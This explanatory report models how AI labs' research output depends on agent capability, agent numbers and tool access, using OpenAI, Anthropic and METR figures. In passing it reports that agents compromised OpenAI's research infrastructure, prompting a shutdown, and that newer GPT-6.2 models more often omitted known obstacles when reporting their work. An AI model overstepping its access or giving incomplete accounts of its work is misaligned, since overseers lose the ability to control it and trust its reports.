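# How AI research capacity scales with model capability, agent numbers and tool access

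## What research capacity is and how a frontier lab uses it

Research capacity is the amount of useful research that an AI laboratory's people and AI agents can together do in a given time. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a code base or a search engine. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts agents with older chatbots, which answer questions. A user can hand an agent a whole task and leave it to inspect files, run commands and change documents. Frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now use such agents in their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the combined running time of the company's agents overtook the combined working time of its research staff in the summer of 2026. It is much harder to establish how much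 research those extra hours yield than to count them.

### From an idea to a production model

One of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November 2026, came from a researcher in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The researcher was developing the idea with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) relays this account from OpenAI's interviews with its own staff.

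OpenAI describes the usual route from a working idea to a model that customers use. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge whether a model performs better with it, and write the software to test it at scale. They catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run, which produces the model. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Running Codex, testing the idea and carrying out the core run all require chips. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up.

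Codex's part in this idea should not be taken as typical. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. Two months later, some of them described ideas they had worked out in conversation with Codex, while their colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of theirs. These are recollections by employees of the company that sells Codex, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerged from a conversation.

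Identifying which parts of the work agents do requires a list of those parts. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks in six phases. It is named after O*NET, the database economists use to study the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. O*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. For its closest match to an AI researcher, the first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". In September, OpenAI adopted Epoch's phases to sort what its own agents do. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an idea like the one above.

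| Phase | What it covers | For one research idea |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choose whether the idea deserves a trial |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Specify the change and a fair test of it |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the trial code, prepare the data |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Launch the trial, watch it, restart it after a fault |
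| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Compare the result with a run that lacks the change |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Report to the people who plan the core run |

Epoch divides the phases further. "Run", for example, splits into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch split a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and OpenAI's later figures suggest that this was sensible. In the November 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeed on their own in 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run but in only 35 percent of assignments to launch one, though both tasks belong to the same phase. They succeed in 25 percent of assignments on code that runs and serves finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete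 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same data: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for research infrastructure. High-level planning, which falls under "Decide", made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote as of August.

These success rates are OpenAI's estimates, and they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers who find that agents do a task badly stop delegating it, or delegate only the easy cases. Epoch acknowledges that the list is limited to research as people do it now. Agents that exchange results directly may not need a memo summarising the key takeaways, so a lab could skip that task without automating it.

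### Running time, useful work, output and progress

Public discussion of AI research often treats four quantities as one. The easiest to measure is agent running time. OpenAI counts it in agent-workdays of eight hours, so four agents that run for six hours each make three agent-workdays. The unit measures only time, so an agent that makes no progress all day adds as much to the total as one that spends the day finding a bug. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this ratio may sound like additional researchers.

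Useful research work is the amount of human work that the agents' running time replaces, minus the time people spend supervising them. For example, if an agent-workday replaces a fifth of a human workday, ten agent-workdays are worth two days of a researcher's time before supervision is subtracted. The real value varies with the task and the model. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of the researchers interviewed for the November report also complained of "AI slop", poor work that someone has to review closely before anyone builds on it.

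Research output is the results of the work. For example, OpenAI said in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves models to users, which cut serving costs by 20 percent. Useful work does not always lead to such output. A team can design and run a trial well and learn that the idea fails. That knowledge has some value, but it does not immediately make a model better or cheaper.

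Progress in model capability is narrower still, because a lab also wants other kinds of results. Cutting serving costs by 20 percent doesn't make a model more capable, though it lets the same budget run 25 percent more agents (1/0.8 = 1.25), which may help later research. OpenAI's documented research effort on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Most of that effort is also unlikely to appear in a capability score.

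Running time can therefore rise a long way without producing useful research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports a small experiment in which a core team at Princeton gave frontier agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with computing power, thousands of dollars of credits and six days. A single agent that works around the clock for six days logs eighteen agent-workdays. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, often based on poor or synthetic data, and they stopped with more than half of their credits unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading.

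The same gap may exist at the scale of a whole lab, though the evidence there is less clear. Between May and October 2026, agent use at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, roughly elevenfold. OpenAI tracks capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. By that measure, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against the 14 points a year that Epoch finds for the frontier since late 2024, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Capability kept rising, but its pace did not increase nearly as much as agent use. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different versions of the index and start at different dates, most of OpenAI's period precedes the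 surge in agent use, and work done in October will reach released models only later. Agents may well have contributed, but one cannot infer the speed of progress from the number of hours they run.

### Three uses of compute

Compute, the processing power of a lab's chips, goes to three things that matter here. Training compute produces the models that the lab releases. Experiment compute pays for trial training runs and tests. Inference compute runs models that the lab has already trained, and that includes every agent at work on research. (Customers' requests use inference compute too, so a lab's agents compete with its customers for chips.)

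In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how each use of compute contributes to AI progress. Experiment compute and inference compute help researchers and agents find better algorithms. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which means a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency and training compute then determine how capable the next model is. By one simple measure they cite, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. For the GPT-6.2 Astra idea, the conversation with Codex used inference compute and the trials used experiment compute. If the idea made training more efficient, the core run produced a better model with the same training compute.

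A lab can shift chips between jobs quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Those chips moved between models, not between the three uses, but a lab faces a similar choice between uses because a chip running an agent cannot run a trial at the same time.

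OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30 percent of compute and 40 percent of headcount. The trades were hypothetical, so the answers reflect enthusiasm at least as much as productivity, but they suggest that researchers already regard agents as an input on the scale of compute and staff.

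### Capability, numbers, and tools and access

Economists have a more exact way to describe how much an input matters. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one percent and all the others stay fixed. In symbols, for an output Y and an input X:

ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X

If the elasticity of research output with respect to the number of agents is 0.5 (again only for illustration), one percent more agents yields half a percent more output. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 as agents are added, output grows as the square root of their number, so doubling the agents yields about 41 percent more output. Elasticity assumes that all else stays fixed, a condition that is easy to break in practice. If a lab doubles its agents by taking chips away from experiments, it changes two inputs at once, and the resulting change in output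 doesn't measure the elasticity of either.

Agents can add to research capacity through their capability, their numbers and their access to tools, and each factor may have a different elasticity. Capability is what a single agent can do. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that would take a human two to four hours that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent, though part of that rise may reflect a change in what researchers delegated. General test scores are an imperfect guide to capability. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

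The number of agents is how many work at once. Tools and access cover what an agent can use: the code base, the means to launch an experiment, the internet and a share of the chips. Access can change overnight. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it ran training on, on 20 July 2026, and then restored it with heavy restrictions. Compute used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, although the staff and models were the same as the week before.

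Agent labour differs most from human labour in how quickly a lab can add more of it. To add a hundred researchers, a lab has to find them, persuade them to join and wait while they learn its code and methods, but it can start a hundred more copies of a model it already has on the same day if enough chips are free. Compute limits the number of agents, and that limit is rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and threefold at OpenAI. If prices and the share of compute used for research agents stayed constant, agent labour could grow at the same rate without any new hires.

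Whether copies of a model can replace hires is a separate question. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. That result favours the copies, at least for engineering help, though the sample is tiny and the product is OpenAI's own. But a hundred copies of one model share its blind spots, whereas a hundred recruits would not all have the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if agents can help with only some parts of research, human labour becomes the bottleneck and each further unit of compute used to run agents adds less.

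## A simple model of research output

A simple model can relate agents' running time to a lab's research output. It starts from the assumption most favourable to agents, that their work simply adds to human work, and then replaces the assumptions that are hard to defend. The model is too crude for forecasting, but it shows which inputs have a large effect on research output and which have little.

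A hypothetical lab runs five agent-workdays for every human workday. This is less than Infobae reports for OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI's reported average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, or about eight per working day in a five-day week.

### Adding agent work to human work

If agents do the same kind of work as people, only at a different rate, the lab's total work W is

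W = H + qK

where H is the number of human workdays, K the number of agent-workdays, and q the human-equivalent value, meaning the number of human workdays of research that one agent-workday replaces. With H = 1 and K = 5, the total is 1.5 if q is 0.1, 3.5 if q is 0.5, and 6 if q is 1. The agents' running time is the same in all three cases.

Supervision lowers q. Suppose an agent-workday replaces a tenth of a human workday, or 48 minutes, and someone spends half an hour briefing the agent and checking its work. The net gain is 18 minutes, and the lab's total falls from 1.5 to about 1.2. At q = 1, the same half-hour only lowers the total from 6 to about 5.7. From here on, q is net of supervision.

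When OpenAI polled researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40 percent of the team's headcount. This gives an indirect hint at q. If the remaining 60 percent, with agents, can match the full team without them, then 0.6 × (1 + 5q) = 1 in the hypothetical lab, and q is about 0.13. With eight agent-workdays per human workday, it would be about 0.08. The inference is shaky because the question was hypothetical and the arithmetic assumes the additive model. Still, both values are much closer to 0.1 than to 1.

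The additive model treats people and agents as substitutes, with one agent-workday worth q human workdays whatever the task and however many agents are already at work. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if research labour is a single quantity that can be added up, some number of first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably considers this implausible.

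The assumption is much more reasonable for an AI system that can do everything a researcher does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a system that could replace any remote worker in AI research and development, and argues that, shortly after such a system exists, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers now. A lab with such agents would never have to wait for a person, so W could grow with K indefinitely. OpenAI's present agents fail at most assignments to launch a training run, so they are not yet capable of this.

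### Crowding

Twice as much work need not produce twice as many results. If two teams run the same experiment, the lab has paid twice for one finding. The usual correction is to raise total work to a power:

Y = (H + qK)^λ

Here Y is research output, and λ, the parallel returns, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no crowding. At λ = 0.5, an illustrative value, the hypothetical lab's totals of 1.5, 3.5 and 6 shrink to outputs of about 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4. So even if agents were as good as human researchers hour for hour, adding five agent-workdays to each human workday would give the lab less than two and a half times the output of its staff alone. Labs of any size gain by the same factor if their ratio of agents to people is the same.

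Growth economists use the same exponent, though they usually apply it to the rate at which a technology improves. This single number covers losses from both duplicated effort and coordination. It is also the same for people and agents, so the hundredth copy of a model adds as much to predicted output as an equally productive hundredth recruit, even though the copy is more likely to repeat what the other ninety-nine have tried.

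If λ is constant, every doubling of work multiplies output by the same factor. At λ = 0.5 that factor is about 1.41, so a lab that wants a thousand times the output needs a million times the work. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists often write the growth model with constant exponents, but they do not assume constancy themselves. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the assumption fails for very large numbers of researchers. He gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps cannot start until others finish.

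Trammell therefore proposes that useful research input is the smaller of the labour available and the labour that current methods of dividing and recombining work can absorb. On this view, the power law may describe a lab with a moderate number of agents, but output eventually reaches a ceiling that only better coordination methods or faster tools can raise. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the more important constraint. Agents could change that, because their numbers can grow much faster than the number of human researchers. How quickly the ceiling would rise is an empirical question that, in his words, "has barely been studied".

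### Work that agents cannot do

Both formulas so far allow an agent-workday to count towards any task. Suppose instead that agents can help with only part of the work. Let s be the share of research time that went, before there were agents, to tasks they can speed up, and let m be the factor by which they speed those tasks up. If a project used to take ten days and agents can help with five of them, it now takes 5 + 5/m days. In general, the whole speeds up by

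1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a system runs when only some of its parts improve. As m grows, s/m shrinks towards zero but 1 − s stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 2 when s = 0.5, or 10 when s = 0.9.

| Share of work that agents speed up (s) | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
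| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Agents that do half of the work 100 times faster speed up the whole by a factor of 1.98, the same as agents that do 99 percent of the work twice as fast.

Experiments on AI assistance tend to measure m for a single task. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang, who gave writing tasks to 453 professionals. AI assistance cut the time they needed by 40 percent, which makes m about 1.7. If writing takes up a tenth of a researcher's time, the same assistance speeds up their work as a whole by only about 4 percent.

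An agent that often fails has a low m even if it works fast. As an invented example, suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the task by hand whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of 46 percent, OpenAI's October figure for tasks of two to four hours, the researcher still spends 2.1 hours on the average task, so m is only 1.4. With the 79 percent that OpenAI reports for monitoring training runs, m would be 2.7. With the 25 percent it reports for code that serves finished models, m would be 1.1, and delegation would hardly be worthwhile. The time spent on briefing and checking also limits m. Even an agent that never failed would reach an m of only 6 unless people got faster at briefing and checking.

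The task-share formula holds if each piece of research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that more code cannot make up for a lack of judgement about which experiment to run. Economists call such tasks complements. OpenAI appears to expect something similar. In September it wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the company's measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

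### Substitutes or complements?

The additive model treats agents as substitutes for people, so enough of them can replace anyone. The task-share formula treats them as complements, so plentiful agent labour makes the remaining human work more valuable. In the hypothetical lab with q = 1, the additive model gives a total of 6, while the task-share formula with s = 0.5 allows at most 2.

Tadepalli's model contains both pictures and shows when each applies. In his model, people can do every research task and agents can do a share s of them, and the lab divides the labour so as to get the most research done. While agent labour is scarce, the lab can put all of it on tasks that agents can do and move people to the rest. Nothing goes to waste, and the total is H + qK, as in the additive model. This works as long as

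s ≥ qK / (H + qK)

If the share of tasks that agents can do is smaller than the share of total labour they supply, the extra agent labour goes to tasks that already have plenty, and people become the scarce input.

For the hypothetical lab, the threshold is 33 percent of tasks at q = 0.1, 71 percent at q = 0.5 and 83 percent at q = 1. The additive model is therefore easiest to defend for weak agents, because their contribution is small enough for the lab to find a use for all of it. As agents become more productive, they must also be able to do a larger share of tasks, or the additive total will overstate what the lab gains.

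With fixed proportions, the lab's capacity relative to its staff alone is the smaller of the additive total and 1/(1 − s). But fixed proportions are the strictest case. A real team has some room to trade one kind of work for another. For example, it might run a wide sweep of cheap trials when nobody has time to think hard about which trial to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much room there is, and σ = 0 means none. For values between 0 and 1, Tadepalli's ceiling is

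1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

At s = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 if σ is 0, 4 if σ is 0.5, and 5.9 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from an economic model by Epoch AI. The table applies his formula to the hypothetical lab, assuming agents can do half of the tasks.

| Human-equivalent value (q) | Additive total | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.61) | Fixed proportions with crowding (λ = 0.5) |
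|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

At q = 0.1, the additive and fixed-proportions models give the same output, because agents supply a third of the labour and can do half of the tasks. At q = 1, before accounting for crowding, output is 2 human workdays under fixed proportions and 6 under the additive model. Doubling q from 0.5 to 1 adds 2.5 human workdays to the additive total but does not change the fixed-proportions total.

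Some evidence on σ comes from outside AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) draws on an earlier study, which he co-wrote, of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The inputs to research appeared to be complements in every field, and the median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. That study looked at how research output varied with the people who did it, so the result may not carry over to people and machines. Jones also suggests a simpler test, which is whether progress speeds up enormously when someone finds a way to do one important research task vastly better. Economists rely on regression analysis, and he estimates that inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him a lifetime. Computers have long done this quickly, yet economics did not advance by orders of magnitude. The example is persuasive but limited,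 because arithmetic is a small part of research and agents can already help with a much wider range of tasks.

### Capability and tools

So far q, s and m have been fixed numbers, but all three depend on how capable the AI model is and on what the lab allows it to use.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a compact way to bring in capability. They define effective agent labour, N, as

N = K · C^γ

where K is the quantity of agent labour, C is the capability of the model and γ (gamma) is the weight of capability against quantity. One percent more K raises N by one percent, and one percent more C raises it by γ percent. In the additive model, this amounts to making q proportional to C^γ. Total work becomes H + q₀N, where q₀ is the human-equivalent value of a reference model for which C = 1.

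Interpreting γ requires a scale for C, and capability has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one extra point on the index multiplies C by about 2.7. If γ is 0.2, which is within the range of 0.15 to 0.3 that they infer from older estimates, one more point makes each unit of agent labour worth 22 percent more, and three and a half points have the same effect as doubling the number of agents.

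In their version, K is the amount of inference compute, whereas in the hypothetical lab it is running time. The distinction matters when a better model needs more compute to run. If a new model does 22 percent more useful work per hour but needs 30 percent more compute, a lab with a fixed number of chips has to run fewer agents and ends up with about 6 percent less effective labour. The lab might still prefer the new model, because it may be able to do tasks the old one could not.

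That possibility exposes a weakness in the formula, the same problem as with the computer-science students. If γ is 0.2, between seven and eight copies of a model are always worth one copy of a model ten points better. This may be about right for searching through training settings, where the lab can try several candidates and keep the best. But if the weaker model cannot do a task at all, extra copies don't help. Capability therefore also has to enter the formula through s. Tadepalli's model also makes this distinction. An AI that does a familiar task better or more cheaply supplies more labour, and only an AI that can do a new task raises the share s.

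To estimate how s changes, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half of the time. He assumes that agents can do every task shorter than their horizon, h, and no task longer than it. He also assumes that long tasks become rarer according to a power law with exponent k. The share of work left to people is then

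1 − s ∝ h^(−k)

so each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. Tadepalli estimates k from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to test models. His central value, 1.31, implies that each doubling removes about 60 percent of what is left. A lab with s = 0.5 would move to s = 0.8 after one doubling, and under fixed proportions its ceiling would rise from 2 to 5. With his lowest and highest values of k, 0.52 and 1.87, the new ceiling would be 2.9 or 7.3.

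This is a clever way to work around missing data, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. The 96 tasks are a test suite, and nobody knows how closely their lengths match those of tasks inside a frontier lab. The sharp cut-off is also doubtful, because OpenAI's agents do far better at monitoring training runs than at launching them, which suggests that the kind of task matters as well as its length.

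Tools and access affect the same parameters. If agents have no permission to launch training runs, that work doesn't count toward s, however capable the agents are. A faster way to test code raises m, because researchers spend less time checking. When OpenAI shut down its training service in July 2026, the share of work its agents could do presumably fell within a day, although the models had not changed.

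### Which parameter matters most

With fixed proportions, and leaving aside the compute that experiments need, the whole model fits on one line:

Y = [ the smaller of H + q₀KC^γ and H/((1 − s) + s/m) ]^λ

Which parameter matters most depends on which of the two terms is smaller. The first term is smaller when agents supply little of the labour. In the hypothetical lab with q = 0.1 and s = 0.5, doubling either the number of agents or their human-equivalent value raises total work from 1.5 to 2, if m is high. Raising s has no effect, because the agents have not yet run out of tasks they can do. Crowding reduces output only from 1.5 to 1.2, even at λ = 0.5. If the rough inference from OpenAI's headcount poll is anywhere near right, the first term is still the smaller one at labs today.

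Once agent labour is plentiful, s matters most. With q = 1 and s = 0.5, a lab gains nothing by doubling its agents, but raising s to 0.8 lifts the ceiling from 2 to 5. In a more general example from Jones, with σ = 0.5, machines already do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending. If AI then takes over a quarter of the remaining human tasks and becomes infinitely productive, progress speeds up at most fourfold. If it takes over 90 percent of them, the limit is 225-fold. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Even millions of geniuses would not make progress ten times faster unless AI could do at least about half of the tasks that people still do.

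The speed-up factor m matters mainly while it is low. At s = 0.9, raising m from 2 to 10 nearly triples the overall speed, while raising it from 10 to 100 less than doubles it. If agents can do almost everything, λ becomes decisive. A lab with a hundred times the labour of its human staff would have a hundred times the output at λ = 1, ten times at λ = 0.5 and only about four times at λ = 0.3.

The most important parameters have the least data. OpenAI publishes the ratio of agent-workdays to researchers, but no lab appears to have published a direct measurement of q. Tadepalli describes the share of tasks AI can do as unobserved. The nearest attempt he found is by Favaro and Wright at Anthropic, who sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings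 or use them to find the bottlenecks.

Even a full list would leave open the harder question of how much of the work has to stay human. As *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out, the published estimates for knowledge work come from studies of how people spend their time now, and none of them measures the minimum that the work requires. A researcher who spends a fifth of the week in meetings may need all of those meetings or almost none, and under fixed proportions the ceiling depends on how many are needed.

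Labs could help estimate how much agent labour adds to research effort, without measuring it directly, by publishing the share of their research budgets that they spend on running agents. If a lab minimises the cost of its research, economic theory implies that the share of its budget spent on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. A lab that spends 10 percent of its budget on running agents would then get 0.1 percent more research effort from 1 percent more agent labour. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this share. Even published figures would show only what labs believe their agents are worth, and those beliefs could be wrong.

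## How capability changes what one agent can do

A more capable model can raise q, the human-equivalent value of an agent-workday, by finishing longer tasks, failing less often on tasks of a given length, or choosing better what to try. Labs have published much more about task length and reliability than about how well models choose what to try.

An agent that can work longer without new instructions needs less supervision. Over an eight-hour day, an agent that can work alone for half an hour needs sixteen sets of instructions, whereas one that can work alone for four hours needs two. If a researcher takes ten minutes to check the last piece of work and write the next instructions, the less capable agent takes up 2 hours and 40 minutes of the researcher's day and the more capable one 20 minutes. Greater reliability saves the time people would otherwise spend redoing failed work. An agent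 also needs judgement to choose work worth doing, since an experiment can be run flawlessly without teaching anyone anything.

### Success on researchers' own requests

The best data on task length and reliability come from OpenAI, which rates the outcomes of requests its researchers made during their work. An AI classifier examines each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

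These gains save more time than their size suggests, because delegating a task takes roughly the same time whether or not the agent succeeds. Suppose again that briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and that the researcher does the task by hand if the agent fails. Delegating a three-hour task then saves an average of 11 minutes at a success rate of 23 percent and 53 minutes at 46 percent. For a six-hour task, raising the success rate from 13 to 35 percent raises the average saving from 17 minutes to 96. In both cases, the saving grows by about twice the factor that the success rate does.

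The arithmetic assumes that the half-hour check catches every failure. According to TechRadar, work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Newer models may not make checking easier. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If checking took another 45 minutes, the saving on the three-hour task at a 46 percent success rate would shrink from 53 minutes to 8.

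The success rates may be inaccurate because the classifier can be wrong about the outcome or about how long a person would have needed. In its September figures, OpenAI also counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. If that excluded a third of all tasks, for example, a measured rate of 46 percent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31 to 64 percent. The unaided rate also leaves out tasks that agents complete with some help. If more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involve human intervention, as they did before the September report, the success rate including those tasks is more than twice the unaided rate.

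The most serious problem is that part of the rise may come from a change in what researchers delegate. Suppose, hypothetically, that they delegate only monitoring training runs and writing code that serves finished models, and that agents' success rates stay at the levels OpenAI reports, 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for writing the code. If monitoring grows from a fifth of requests to three fifths, the overall success rate climbs from 36 to 57 percent even though the agents have not improved.

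There is some evidence that the mix of tasks shifted. In January, OpenAI's agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August every kind of work had grown, especially technical help and monitoring, which are what agents do best. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* puts their success rate at 72 percent for technical questions, just behind monitoring, compared with 29 percent for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. But researchers were also handing over more high-level work, which would push the success rate down. The published figures don't show how much of the rise from 23 to 46 percent would remain if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. A lab could easily work this out by applying the March mix to the October success rates.

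For technical help, at least, there is evidence of improvement besides the classifier's results. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people now ask those questions instead. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't depend on an AI's opinion of another AI's work. It also shows a benefit that success rates don't measure, which is the time agents save the engineers who would otherwise have answered the questions.

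### Time horizons

METR's time horizon compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 succeeded half of the time on tasks that take people about 110 minutes, though the model may finish them much faster.

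By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks long enough to measure the horizons of new models. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half of the time, so estimating it requires tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50 percent point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few results and on the shape of the curve that METR fits to them.

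Uncertainty about the horizon matters for the simple model of research output because Tadepalli uses the horizon to estimate how much work agents cannot do. Under his central assumption about how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, an AI model with a 64-hour horizon would leave people 84 percent less work than one with a 16-hour horizon. METR cannot reliably distinguish between those two AI models with its current tasks.

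OpenAI's success rates allow a rough estimate of the horizon on real requests. If the typical task is about 2.8 or 5.7 hours long, depending on the band, and success falls with length along the kind of curve METR uses, the task length with a 50 percent success rate was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, implying a doubling roughly every five months. Two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve, and the caveats about delegation also apply.

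Even so, 50 minutes is far shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured in the same month. The models came from different companies, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's request may depend on code that few people understand or on a purpose the researcher has not fully explained. A lab trying to estimate q can learn more from success on its own requests than from a time horizon measured on a test suite.

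In the same figures, success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would if agents had a constant chance of making a fatal error in every hour of work. With a constant chance, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at 46 percent of three-hour tasks would succeed at about 21 percent of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35 percent of tasks in the longer band in October. In March they succeeded at 13 percent, compared with a predicted 5 percent. One explanation is that agents notice and correct some of their mistakes. Another is that tasks differ in kind more than in length, so that some long tasks, such as watching a training run, are easy for an agent while some short ones are nearly impossible. If the second explanation is right, longer horizons alone will not enable agents to do the kinds of work they now fail at.

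### The share of research that agents lead

Unlike success rates, which cover only the requests that researchers make, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index (Favaro and Wright) covers the company's research as a whole. It rates the automation of each kind of work from level 0 to level 5. At level 4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. In August 2026, 26 percent of the company's AI research and development was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February.

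The figure is closer to s, the share of work that agents can speed up, than any success rate is, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of the research gets done without people. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and without supervision, and the rest took as long as before, research with fixed proportions would go 1.35 times as fast. If supervision took a third of the time that the work used to take, the factor would be 1.21. Agents also help with work at lower levels, so the total effect may be larger than either number.

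Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness. The ratings may miss work that researchers did away from the keyboard, and a model that tends to overrate AI contributions would inflate every category. A consistent bias would affect the level more than the trend, so the rise since February is better evidence than the 26 percent figure. But the models doing the rating may have changed along with the models doing the research, which would make the trend less reliable too.

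### Work with a score

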